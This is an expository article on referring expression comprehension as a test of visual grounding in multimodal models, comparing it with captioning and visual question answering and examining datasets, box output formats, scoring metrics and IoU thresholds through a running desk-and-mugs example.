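# Referring expression comprehension as a test of visual grounding in multimodal models

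## The task and the two tests it is compared with

In referring expression comprehension (REC), an artificial intelligence system receives an image and a referring expression, a phrase that describes one object in the image, and returns that object's location. The location is usually a bounding box, an upright rectangle defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners. Researchers use REC to test visual grounding in multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. Visual grounding is the linking of words to the part of an image they describe. Two more familiar tests of these models, image captioning and visual question answering (VQA), accept answers in words.

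### One desk, three tasks

An example photograph, 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high, shows a desk with a laptop in the middle. One white mug and one blue mug stand to the left of the laptop, and three white mugs stand to its right.

In the standard version of image captioning, as defined in *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (Mogadala, Kalimuthu and Klakow, 2019), the model gets only the photograph and writes a sentence about the whole of it, such as "A laptop on a desk with several mugs". In VQA the model gets the photograph and a question, such as "How many mugs are white?", and answers "four". In REC it gets the photograph and an expression, such as "the white mug left of the laptop", and returns four numbers that define a box around that mug. Here the box runs from the point (400, 600) to the point (560, 780), in pixels across and down from the top left corner. That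 mug is the target, and the other four mugs are distractors, meaning objects of the target's category in the same image.

The distinction between VQA and REC is partly a matter of wording. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, note that REC becomes question answering if one asks where in the image the red car is and the answer must be a box. The two tasks differ in the form of the reply. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in multimodal models, prompts models for short words or phrases when the question is about text in an image, and for the box coordinates of the region a sentence describes when the task is grounding.

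Object detection also returns boxes, but it works from a fixed list of category labels, as Qiao, Deng and Wu (2020) explain in their survey *Referring Expression Comprehension*. A detector looking for mugs would be correct to return boxes for all five on this desk. The hard part of REC is telling the target from other objects of the same kind.

### Descriptions that single out one thing

Linguists and computer scientists studied referring expressions long before anyone tested models on photographs. Krahmer and van Deemter (2012), in *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions*, trace programs that produce them back to SHRDLU, a language system that Winograd described in 1972. Most of this research concerned the speaker's task, in which the program is given an object and has to produce an expression that identifies it. REC is the listener's task of finding the object from the expression.

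Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, gave the speaker's problem an exact form. They treat each object as a bundle of properties, such as being a mug or being white. Let r be the object the speaker means, and let C contain every other object the hearer is attending to. A set of properties L is a distinguishing description of r if two conditions hold:

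1. Every property in L is true of r.
2. For every object c in C, at least one property in L is false of c.

In the desk example, let L consist of "mug", "white" and "left of the laptop", all of which are true of the target. "White" is needed to rule out the blue mug, and "left of the laptop" is needed to rule out the three white mugs on the right.

A listener can apply the same conditions in the other direction, ruling out objects with each word or phrase. "Mug" leaves five objects, "white" leaves four and "left of the laptop" leaves one. The objects that fit what the speaker has said so far form the candidate set, and an expression succeeds when that set contains only one object.

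Dale and Reiter's set C contains the laptop and anything else in view as well as the four distractors on the desk, and they call all of its members potential distractors. For photographs, the narrower sense of "distractor" has some experimental support. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) compared the target with different groups of surrounding objects, and a comprehension model improved most when the target was compared with objects of its own category.

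Dale and Reiter add a third condition, that the hearer knows or can easily perceive that the first two hold. "The mug from my sister" might be true of exactly one mug on the desk, but nobody could identify it from the photograph.

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation normally cooperate, and he set out maxims that describe how. Two of them concern how much a speaker should say. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives them, a contribution should be as informative as is required, and no more informative than that. "The white mug" breaks the first maxim on this desk, since four mugs fit that description. Breaking the second can also confuse a listener. In Dale and Reiter's example, someone who hears "Sit by the brown wooden table" in a room with a single table may start to wonder why the colour and the wood matter.

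People often include more detail than a listener needs to identify an object. In a typical experiment from the psychological work that Dale and Reiter review, speakers saw a white bird, a black cup and a white cup. When asked to identify the bird, they generally said "the white bird", though "the bird" would have been enough. This matters for any test built on human descriptions, because a model can find the object without using the surplus word.

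### The game and the three test sets

Earlier collections of referring expressions mostly used computer-drawn objects, or a few real ones against a plain background. Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues (2014) used ordinary photographs in *ReferItGame*. They found descriptions of whole images open-ended and difficult to evaluate automatically, so they chose the narrower problem of referring to one object and built a two-player online game to collect the data.

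The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined in red and types a description of that object. The second player sees the description and the photograph without the outline, and clicks where the object seems to be. If the click lands on the right object, both players score and swap roles; otherwise they do neither. A timer keeps the descriptions quick. The game produced 130,525 expressions for 96,654 objects. Each expression has a record that a player, or in a minority of games a program standing in for a missing partner, matched it to the right object.

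Mao and colleagues noted that some photographs in this first collection contained only one object of a given kind, so a player could write "car" without risk of confusion. The three datasets that became standard, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg (together the RefCOCO family), address this problem by using images with at least two objects of the target's category. The images come from Microsoft's COCO collection, which includes outlines of objects in 80 common categories.

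| Test set | Who wrote and checked | Location words | Expressions | Objects | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Two players in the game | Allowed | 142,209 | 50,000 | 3.61 words |
| RefCOCO+ | Two players in the game | Forbidden | 141,564 | 49,856 | 3.53 words |
| RefCOCOg | Separate writers and checkers | Allowed | 104,560 | 54,822 | 8.43 words |

RefCOCO+ adds a list of taboo location words to the game so that players describe appearance, which does not depend on where the viewer stands. In the desk example, the first player could not say "left of the laptop" and would have to find a visible difference among the four white mugs, such as a chipped rim or a logo. If the mugs were identical, no permitted description would single out the target.

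Mao and colleagues at Google collected RefCOCOg without the game. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to write a description of a highlighted object. A different worker then read the description and clicked on the image. The team kept the description if the click fell inside the object's outline. Otherwise, another worker wrote a new one, and the cycle ran up to three times. Each image has two to four objects of the target's type, and the target's box fills at least 5% of the image.

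These arrangements explain the difference in length. The game rewarded brevity under time pressure, while the Google team encouraged rich and natural descriptions. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* illustrates the difference with one giraffe in a group of three. It is "giraffe on left" in RefCOCO, "giraffe with lowered head" in RefCOCO+, and "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" in RefCOCOg.

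Both procedures accept an expression when a player clicks the correct object. A correct click is good evidence that the words can lead a person to the object, but weaker evidence that they fit nothing else. A player who read only "white mug" would pick the right one of the four white mugs on the desk by luck a quarter of the time.

Published scores often carry the labels testA and testB, which are two parts of the test data in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. The images in testA show several people, and those in testB show several objects of some other kind. The RefCOCO family remains in use, although models can get some of its items right without using every word of the expression. In *Jag* (October 2026), Zhu, Lu and colleagues trained and tested a compact grounding model on all three sets in the family.

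### How a system produces a box

The older systems chose from a list. The one that Mao and colleagues built worked in four steps:

1. A proposal program draws a large number of boxes around anything that might be an object.
2. A classifier sorts the boxes into the 80 COCO categories and throws out those with low scores.
3. A network trained to describe regions of images takes each remaining region R and calculates how probable the expression S would be as a description of it. In symbols this is p(S | R, I), where I is the image.
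4. The system returns the region with the highest value.

The third step looks backwards, since the system has the expression and wants the region. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(R | S, I) = p(S | R, I) · p(R | I) / Σ p(S | R′, I) · p(R′ | I)

The sum runs over all regions R′ on the list, so it is the same for every candidate. If a speaker is equally likely to talk about any region, p(R | I) is also the same for every candidate, and ranking by p(S | R, I) picks the same region as ranking by p(R | S, I). Mao and colleagues made that assumption, but noted that in real applications people are more likely to comment on some regions than others.

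In the desk example, the list might contain the five mugs, the laptop and a lamp. The network scores how well "the white mug left of the laptop" matches each of them, and the target should score highest. If the proposal program hasn't drawn a box around the target, the network can't select it.

Most current multimodal models don't use the list. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes how an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches, for instance 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into numbers that the language model can process alongside the words of the prompt. The model then generates its answer, including the box, as tokens, the units of text it works with.

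Some models write coordinates as ordinary digits, and others use special tokens that each stand for one position along an axis. The model in *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 of these tokens, so each one covers 1.6 pixels of the desk photograph's width. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit suggest that plain digits may have an advantage, because a language model has already learned the order of numbers from text but has to learn new position tokens from scratch. They also report that nobody had yet compared the two formats in depth.

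The same box can come out as quite different numbers. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in two and three dimensions, uses a separate prompt for each family of models, and Google Cloud's *bounding box detection* page documents the same order and scale for Gemini. For the target on the desk the conventions give:

| Model family | Order | Scale | The target's box |
|---|---|---|---|
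| GPT, Claude | Horizontal first | Pixels | 400, 600, 560, 780 |
| Qwen | Horizontal first | 0 to 1,000 | 250, 500, 350, 650 |
| Gemini, Gemma | Vertical first | 0 to 1,000 | 500, 250, 650, 350 |

A program that read the last row in Qwen's order would draw a box from (800, 300) to (1040, 420), well away from the mug. These conventions also depend on the prompt. For example, *Point-It-Out* (2025), a grounding benchmark for embodied tasks, prompts GPT for fractions between 0 and 1.

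Because the model answers in text, a parser has to convert the answer into a box. In *IoU-PD* (2026), for example, the parser looks for four coordinates in the reply, arranges them as proper corners and trims any part of the box that falls outside the image. If it cannot recover four valid numbers, the prediction counts as invalid. A scoring program then compares the box with the annotated one, normally by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The main result reported is usually Acc@0.5, the share of items with an IoU of at least 0.5.

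A model can also output the box without writing its coordinates as text. Zhu and colleagues attach a small extra network to a multimodal model. The network takes the model's internal state after the last piece of input and calculates the box's centre, width and height in one step, so there is no text to parse.

All these methods return one box by default, even when no single object fits best. A ranked list always has a top region, even if every region fits badly. The network that Zhu and colleagues add outputs only the four numbers of a box, so it cannot give an empty answer. A model that writes text can give other answers, so the single box is largely a convention of the test. The Qwen prompt in *Point-It-Out* states that "the object always exists" and asks for only one box. But the RefCOCO prompt in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) asks for every object that matches the description,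 and the *GroundAnything* model can write "None" for a category that is absent from the image. Under the one-box convention, a system given only "the white mug" when four mugs fit equally well will return one of their boxes, and its output will not show that the choice was arbitrary.

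## What caption scores and answer scores leave unchecked

To test a multimodal model with captions or questions, an evaluator has to score the text it produces. A model can do well on each of the several standard scoring methods while still confusing one mug on a desk with another.

### Scoring captions

One kind of score compares the model's caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, set out to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write. Their score works in four steps:

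1. Reduce every word to its stem and list the n-grams in each caption, meaning all runs of one to four words.
2. Give each n-gram a weight, which is higher if it is frequent in the caption and lower if it turns up in the captions of many other images.
3. For each length n, treat the weights as a vector g, and average the cosine similarity between the model's caption c and the m reference captions s₁ to sₘ: CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ g(c) · g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖).
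4. Average the results for the four lengths.

If the only reference caption for the desk is "a blue mug is left of the laptop", a model might write "a blue mug is right of the laptop". The two captions share seven of eight single words, five of seven word pairs, three of six three-word sequences and one of five four-word sequences. If every n-gram had the same weight, this false caption would score 0.57, while the true caption "a laptop stands on a desk" would score 0.09. Real weights and more references would change these figures, but the problem would remain. Three mugs on this desk are right of the laptop, and the model has applied the phrase to the wrong mug.

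CIDEr also doesn't penalize a caption for leaving out details that the references leave out. If every reference caption is "a laptop on a desk with several mugs", a model that writes the same gets the top score without having to distinguish one mug from another. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes the version on the COCO evaluation server, which adds clipping and a length penalty to stop people gaming the score, but neither checks whether the caption is true. CIDEr is still used, for instance in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

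In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found cases where a false caption scored higher than an accurate one. For a photograph of a woman talking on a mobile phone, one model added a bench that wasn't there and scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while another model's accurate caption scored 0.54. When a model called TopDown was trained directly to raise its CIDEr score, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2 (on a scale a hundred times larger), but the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

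Their alternative, CHAIR, counts invented objects. It looks for words that name any of the 80 COCO categories and checks them against the image's object labels and reference captions. There are two versions:

- CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

If a model captions the desk "a laptop, a mug and a mouse" and there is no mouse, the caption's CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. "A blue mug right of the laptop" scores 0, the best possible score, because the desk has a mug and a laptop. "A laptop" also scores 0, though it leaves out all five mugs.

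Short captions therefore have an advantage. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the same models two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". With the second prompt, the average caption from LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, grew from about 64 to 91 words, and its CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) still finds more invented objects in longer responses and in more crowded scenes. One remedy is to also report recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does. Recall would be lower for "a laptop" because it omits the mugs, but if recall is counted by category, one mention of a mug counts for all five.

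CLIPScore does without reference captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns the whole image into one vector v of 512 numbers and the whole caption into another, c. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over a range of roughly 0 to 1.

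Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "bicycle" changed to "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption in 87.2% of pairs, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr with one reference caption and 90.6% with four. This is good evidence that CLIPScore can detect the wrong kind of object. It doesn't show whether CLIPScore can detect a caption that swaps the colours of two mugs, which names no wrong object and can contain exactly the same words as the true caption. CLIPScore would have to detect the swap by comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. The version of CLIP they used also shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid, where the target mug would be about as big as one square.

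More recently, evaluators have used language models as judges. In an early case, *Logical Closed Loop* (2024) used GPT-4V to score outputs for accuracy and relevancy, given the image and the instruction. Such a judge could detect that the blue mug is on the wrong side, but only if it grounded the phrase correctly, which is the ability under test.

Some judges never receive the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, studied models that answer questions about images they were not shown. Their judge, GPT-5.5, checks each response against a caption of the image the model did receive. They validated this set-up against 420 human labels, and it suits their purpose. But a judge given only the caption "a laptop on a desk with several mugs" could not check whether the blue mug is on the left.

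### Scoring answers

VQA looks easier to score because the answers are short. But exact match, which compares the model's answer with a stored one, can mark a right answer wrong because of a synonym, a rounding difference or an unexpected format. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) looked for these faults, among others, in 18 widely used benchmarks.

Exact match can also accept a right answer that a model reached by making mistakes. If an image shows four white mugs and one blue one, a model that misses a white mug and counts the blue one as white will still answer "four" when asked how many mugs are white.

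A model can answer a colour question correctly even when it picks the wrong object. Suppose that the white mug on the left is nearer to the laptop than the blue one, and the question is "What colour is the first mug to the left of the laptop?" Three of the other four mugs are white, so a model that picks one of those four at random still answers "white" three times in four. In REC, it would have to draw a box, and the box would be around the wrong mug every time.

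Multiple choice removes the matching problem but gives the model a list that contains the answer. If the options for that question were white, purple, gold and transparent, a model could do well just by knowing what mugs usually look like. Earlier research found that language models can also often pick the right option without reading the question, so *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes a check that gives the model only the image and the options.

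The best-known yes/no test is POPE, which Li and colleagues designed as a more stable replacement for CHAIR. Every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. The absent objects come from three sampling methods, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives 3,000 questions for each:

- Random sampling takes any COCO category that is missing from the image. For the desk this might be a giraffe.
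- Popular sampling takes the missing categories that are most common in the whole dataset, such as a person.
- Adversarial sampling takes missing categories that often appear alongside the objects in the image. Since the desk has a laptop, the question might be about a mouse.

Because POPE has equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no", it exposed a serious bias toward "yes" in models from 2023. On the random questions, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and had an accuracy of 54.43%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is POPE's main measure, was higher at 68.65%, but that is only about two points above the 66.7% a model would get by always answering "yes", with 50% precision and 100% recall.

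POPE checks only whether a kind of object is present. If it asks whether there is a cup on the desk, any of the five mugs justifies a "yes". Li and colleagues left number, attributes and positions to future work. *HalluPrism* (2026) points out that POPE has no explicit spatial relations and tests them with Visual Spatial Reasoning instead, where the model judges captions about left, right, above or below as true or false.

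Even a caption that describes position can fail to reveal a spatial error. The desk has white mugs on both sides of the laptop, so a model that confuses left and right would still correctly judge "A white mug is left of the laptop" to be true. It would misjudge "The blue mug is left of the laptop", because there is only one blue mug.

The MME benchmark asks two complementary yes/no questions about each image, which makes it harder to score well by guessing. *RelCheck* (2026) uses MME's questions on existence, count, position and colour, and reports ordinary accuracy and the share of images with both answers right. A model that guesses each answer at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

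POPE also has labelling errors because it takes its answers from COCO's annotations, which miss some objects. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels and dropped ambiguous questions, and some models that had ranked near the top fell to the bottom. These faults matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that can answer after a single look at the image. POPE marked 234 of these single-look answers wrong, but under the corrected labels 137 were right, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors.

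### How much of a score is luck

A simple formula makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. Suppose a model understands a share u of the items and gets all of those right. On the rest it guesses evenly among k options. Its accuracy a is then

a = u + (1 − u)/k

and rearranging gives

u = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On a balanced yes/no test, 85% accuracy means u = (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. In REC with five candidates, the same accuracy means u = (0.85 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.81. When some answers are more common than others, the actual chance of a lucky guess should replace 1/k. The colour question is an extreme case, because a model that reports the colour of a randomly chosen mug will answer "white" four times in five.

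| Test | Chance of a lucky guess | u at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, balanced | 1/2 | 0.70 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| REC, five candidates | 1/5 | 0.81 |
| Colour of one mug, four of five white | 4/5 | 0.25 |

So a lucky guess is much less likely in REC than on a yes/no question, but almost as likely as on a good multiple-choice question. Five candidates is a reasonable figure for the standard test sets. *VQD* (Acharya, Jariwala and Kanan, 2019) picked one of a detector's boxes at random and was right on 16.51% of RefCOCO's validation items, or about one in six.

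For REC, the formula assumes that the model draws a perfect box around whichever object it picks. In practice, some boxes around the right object are too loose or too tight to count as correct, which makes u too low. The formula also assumes that guesses are spread evenly, but a model that ignores the expression might still do better than chance by choosing the most prominent object.

The assumption that seems hardest to defend is that a model understands an item completely or not at all. A model that understands "white mug" but not "left of the laptop" will be right a quarter of the time. If it did this on every item, the formula with k = 5 would give u = 0.06, which understates the understanding of a model that understood most of the words. It is therefore best to treat u as a correction for luck, not as a measurement of understanding.

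### Questions that need no image

The wording of a question can help a model guess the answer. Acharya and colleagues report that a system could reach 50% accuracy on the first large VQA dataset from the language alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues responded in 2017 with a second version, in which most questions come with two similar photographs that call for different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it can be right about only one of them. Acharya and colleagues add that the second version still had few questions of some kinds, such as those that require reasoning.

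Researchers have since repeated the experiment on much stronger models, removing only the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran six benchmarks on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3). Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail, as if they had seen it.

Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions that Asadi and colleagues ran with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without the images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 23 points out of 51, so the model kept about 45% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

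*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same correction, which amounts to dividing the u without images by the u with them. This can change the results considerably. Before the correction, a small Qwen model kept 83% of its accuracy without images on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so the two benchmarks looked equally weak. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

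Scores without the image also depend on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Developers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess may therefore keep some that a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier multimodal models they tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had presumably learned which answers tend to go with which question wordings.

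Asadi and colleagues removed every benchmark question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of the questions. This filter is probably too strict. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions.

Yuan and colleagues used a test less sensitive to luck. They ran five models eight times each on only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. They then removed the 40.7% of questions on which average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

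They then removed questions that nearly every model got right and questions with faulty answers. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), although scores fell by 20 points on average. Removing the easy questions was bound to cause some of that fall. Asadi and colleagues did find changes in rank on two of their three filtered benchmarks, but they compared only three models. Ordinary VQA scores may therefore be a fair guide to which model is better overall, even if they are a poor measure of any model's visual ability.

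In later results, how much the image helps varies greatly with the questions. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 36% on science questions with the images and 21% without them, and the models noted that something was missing in only 9.2% of their responses without images. Ahmed and colleagues used ten kinds of image, from X-rays to video frames, and found that adding the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point for one kind and by 77 for another.

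Careful test design can mostly keep models from working out answers without seeing the images or video. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which asks about first-person recordings, a text-only model scored 23.8% on questions with four options, in line with chance. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models without images, and they got between 5% and 9% of the basic questions right. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, the strongest recent model in this group of studies, three times on 522 tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times, which suggests that most of its successes were luck.

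A question set can be made to depend on the image without depending on the right part of it. For example, nobody could reliably answer the colour question about the desk without the photograph, but a model that looks at the wrong mug will usually answer correctly.

### The case for asking where

Mao and colleagues argued for referring expressions in 2015, mainly as an alternative to captioning. They called captioning "subjective and ill-posed" because any image has many valid descriptions and there is no clear way to decide which of two is better. A referring expression is good if a listener can use it to find the object, so REC can be scored by whether the listener picks the intended object. Qiao and colleagues repeated the argument in their 2020 survey.

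Mao and colleagues argued that open-ended VQA answers can be as hard to evaluate as captions, while a box is easy to evaluate. Their argument about VQA is weaker today because much of VQA testing now uses multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which are just as easy to mark as boxes. Objective marking also depends on the stored answer being right. POPE's labels contain errors, and boxes can too, since people have to annotate them.

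Acharya and colleagues make the better argument for REC over questions of this kind. A VQA system can produce the right answer without using the relevant region. A box is evidence of what the system picked out, so requiring one makes it harder to be right for the wrong reasons, though a model could still land on the correct mug after using only half the expression. The argument also doesn't establish how often models with correct answers relied on the wrong region. Measuring that takes experiments that ask for both an answer and a location.

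Ye and colleagues provide some related evidence with a grounding task that asks for the coordinate of a named point in a plot. Each question comes with two plots that have different right answers, and the model must get both right. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero on the plots, because a model that gives the same answer twice cannot be right about both. This shows that an evaluator can prevent a model from succeeding through language alone by asking about position. But the answer is still a number in text, so the pairing of plots contributes as much to this result as the subject of the question.

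### What a single box cannot express

The desk photograph supports many statements that are not about the location of one object, such as that four of the mugs are white, that there is no mouse, or that someone has probably been working there for a while. A caption can include any of these and a question can ask about them, but a box around one mug can't express them. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, whereas the usual form of REC assumes the object is present.

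The tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* require more than locating objects. In one, the model must judge whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor without getting up. In another, it must infer what physical process probably made a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. A model could draw accurate boxes around the musician, the conductor and the channel and still answer both questions incorrectly.

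A caption can reasonably leave out some objects. Rohrbach and colleagues note that captions are summaries, and that nobody expects them to name every object in the scene. They cite research on visually impaired people who use automatic captions, some of whom care more about coverage and others more about correctness. Someone who wants to know what is in a photograph may find "a laptop on a desk with several mugs" more useful than the four coordinates of an accurate bounding box.

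## How a predicted box is scored

A predicted box almost never matches the annotated one to the pixel, so a scoring program needs a rule for when a prediction is close enough to count as correct. That rule determines which mistakes lower the model's score.

### Intersection over union

In symbols, the IoU of a predicted box P and an annotated box G is

IoU(P, G) = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

The denominator of intersection over union (IoU) is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the area they share. Boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0, and identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

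*Annotations as Rollouts* (2026), a paper on training multimodal models for video, gives the annotated box and the model's box for the RefCOCO expression "the teddy bear". On a scale of 0 to 1,000 in each direction, the annotated box runs from (182, 260) to (701, 743), and the model's box runs from (179, 256) to (700, 743). They overlap by 250,194 square units and together cover 254,210, so the IoU is 0.98. Converting both boxes to pixels would not change the IoU, because it would multiply every area by the same number.

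A threshold of 0.5 allows much larger errors than this. Suppose the target is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the right size but x pixels too far to one side. The boxes share 100(100 − x) square pixels and cover 100(100 + x), so

IoU = (100 − x) / (100 + x)

If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways, its intersection over union with the true box falls to the passing threshold of 0.5 when the shift is a third of the object's width. That is about 33 pixels for an object 100 pixels wide and about 7 pixels for one 20 pixels wide. A model whose boxes are always 10 pixels too far to one side would pass on the larger object and fail on the smaller one.

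| Error in the box | Limit at IoU 0.5 | Limit at 0.75 | Limit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift, 100-pixel object | 33 pixels | 14 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Sideways shift, 20-pixel object | 7 pixels | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Same shift sideways and down, 100-pixel object | 18 pixels each | 7 pixels each | 3 pixels each |
| Centred but too big, 100-pixel object | 141 pixels a side | 115 pixels a side | 105 pixels a side |

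The last row means that a box can be twice the target's area and still pass at 0.5, which is awkward because such a box has room for a second object. Suppose the blue mug on the desk stands right beside the white target, and their boxes are the same size and just touch. A box around both mugs has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with either one. If the two boxes overlap by a fifth of their width, the combined box is 1.8 widths across, and its IoU with either mug is 1/1.8, or 0.56. A model that drew this box would pass whichever mug was the target, without choosing between them. If there were a gap between the mugs, a box around both would fail.

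Papers differ on whether an IoU of exactly 0.5 counts as correct. Zhu and colleagues accept 0.5 or more, as does *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images. *ExpVG* (Kang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) and *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) require more than 0.5. The difference matters when a predicted box tightly covers two identical mugs that just touch side by side and only one is the target, because the IoU is then exactly 0.5. Such exact ties are probably too rare to change a published score.

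A model can also pass easily when the target is very large. A box around the whole image has an IoU equal to the share of the image that the target fills. According to Chen and colleagues, the largest target in RefCOCO's validation and test sets has the area of a square 607 pixels wide, and no image is larger than 640 by 640 pixels. That target fills about 90% of its image, so a model could pass at a threshold of 0.75 by drawing a box around the whole image.

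### What each threshold rewards

Acc@0.5 is one case of a general score:

Acc@t = items with an IoU of at least t / all items

Chen and colleagues report accuracy at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and a mean accuracy (mAcc) over the nine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. Mean IoU instead averages the overlaps, which gives partial credit for a poor box. *IoU-PD* reports it alongside Acc@0.5 and Acc@0.7.

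These scores can disagree about which model is better. For example, one model might always find the right object but draw a loose box with an IoU of 0.62, while another draws perfect boxes on 62% of items and misses the object entirely on the rest.

| Score | Loose model | Precise model |
|---|---|---|
| Acc@0.5 | 100% | 62% |
| Acc@0.75 | 0% | 62% |
| mAcc | 33% | 62% |
| Mean IoU | 0.62 | 0.62 |

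Acc@0.5 is the more sensible measure here of whether a model can link words to objects, because the model that drew loose boxes understood every expression. Stricter thresholds require a tight box as well as the right object, so a low score at 0.9 is hard to interpret without the score at 0.5.

Pang and Oh (2026), in *Chain-of-Caption*, report results that come close to the imaginary loose model. On RefCOCO they tested two open multimodal models, NVILA-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then NVILA-8B again with their own method:

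| Model | Acc@0.5 | Acc@0.7 | Acc@0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-8B | 82.3% | 39.8% | 4.2% |
| NVILA-8B with Chain-of-Caption | 83.0% | 68.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 78.2% | 44.9% |

The two unaided models are less than 6 points apart on Acc@0.5 and more than 40 points apart on Acc@0.9. Dividing Acc@0.9 by Acc@0.5 gives the share of accepted boxes that are very tight. This share is 51% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for NVILA-8B, which usually finds the right place but draws the boundary badly.

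Chain-of-Caption requires no training. The model first lists five objects in the image, with a description and a box for each, and uses the list as context when it predicts a box for the expression. It then checks whether the region inside the predicted box matches the expression. If not, it adds a caption of the rejected region to the list and tries again. On RefCOCO, this improved Acc@0.5 by less than a point and Acc@0.9 by 28 points. On RefCOCO+, Acc@0.5 fell from 75.8% to 73.6% while Acc@0.9 rose from 3.6% to 29.2%, so whether the method helped depends on the threshold.

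Zhu and colleagues found a similar split. At a threshold of 0.5, their model, which calculates a box in one step, came within a point of a version trained to write coordinates as text on each of the three sets. At 0.75 and 0.9, the version that writes coordinates was more accurate on all three.

A prediction can also miss the 0.5 threshold because the box covers too much or too little of the right object. For "elephant with trunk up", the base model in Zhu and colleagues' study drew a box around the raised trunk instead of the whole elephant. In another item, their trained model boxed the wrong airplane. Both predictions count as zero, so the score doesn't show which error occurred.

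### Points and masks

A model can also answer with a point, as the human players in ReferItGame did by clicking. *Robix* (2025), which describes a model for controlling robots, scores two pointing benchmarks by the share of predicted points that fall inside the object. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) ask models for the centre of every copy of a symbol in images such as architectural drawings, and accept a point within half the symbol's size of the true centre.

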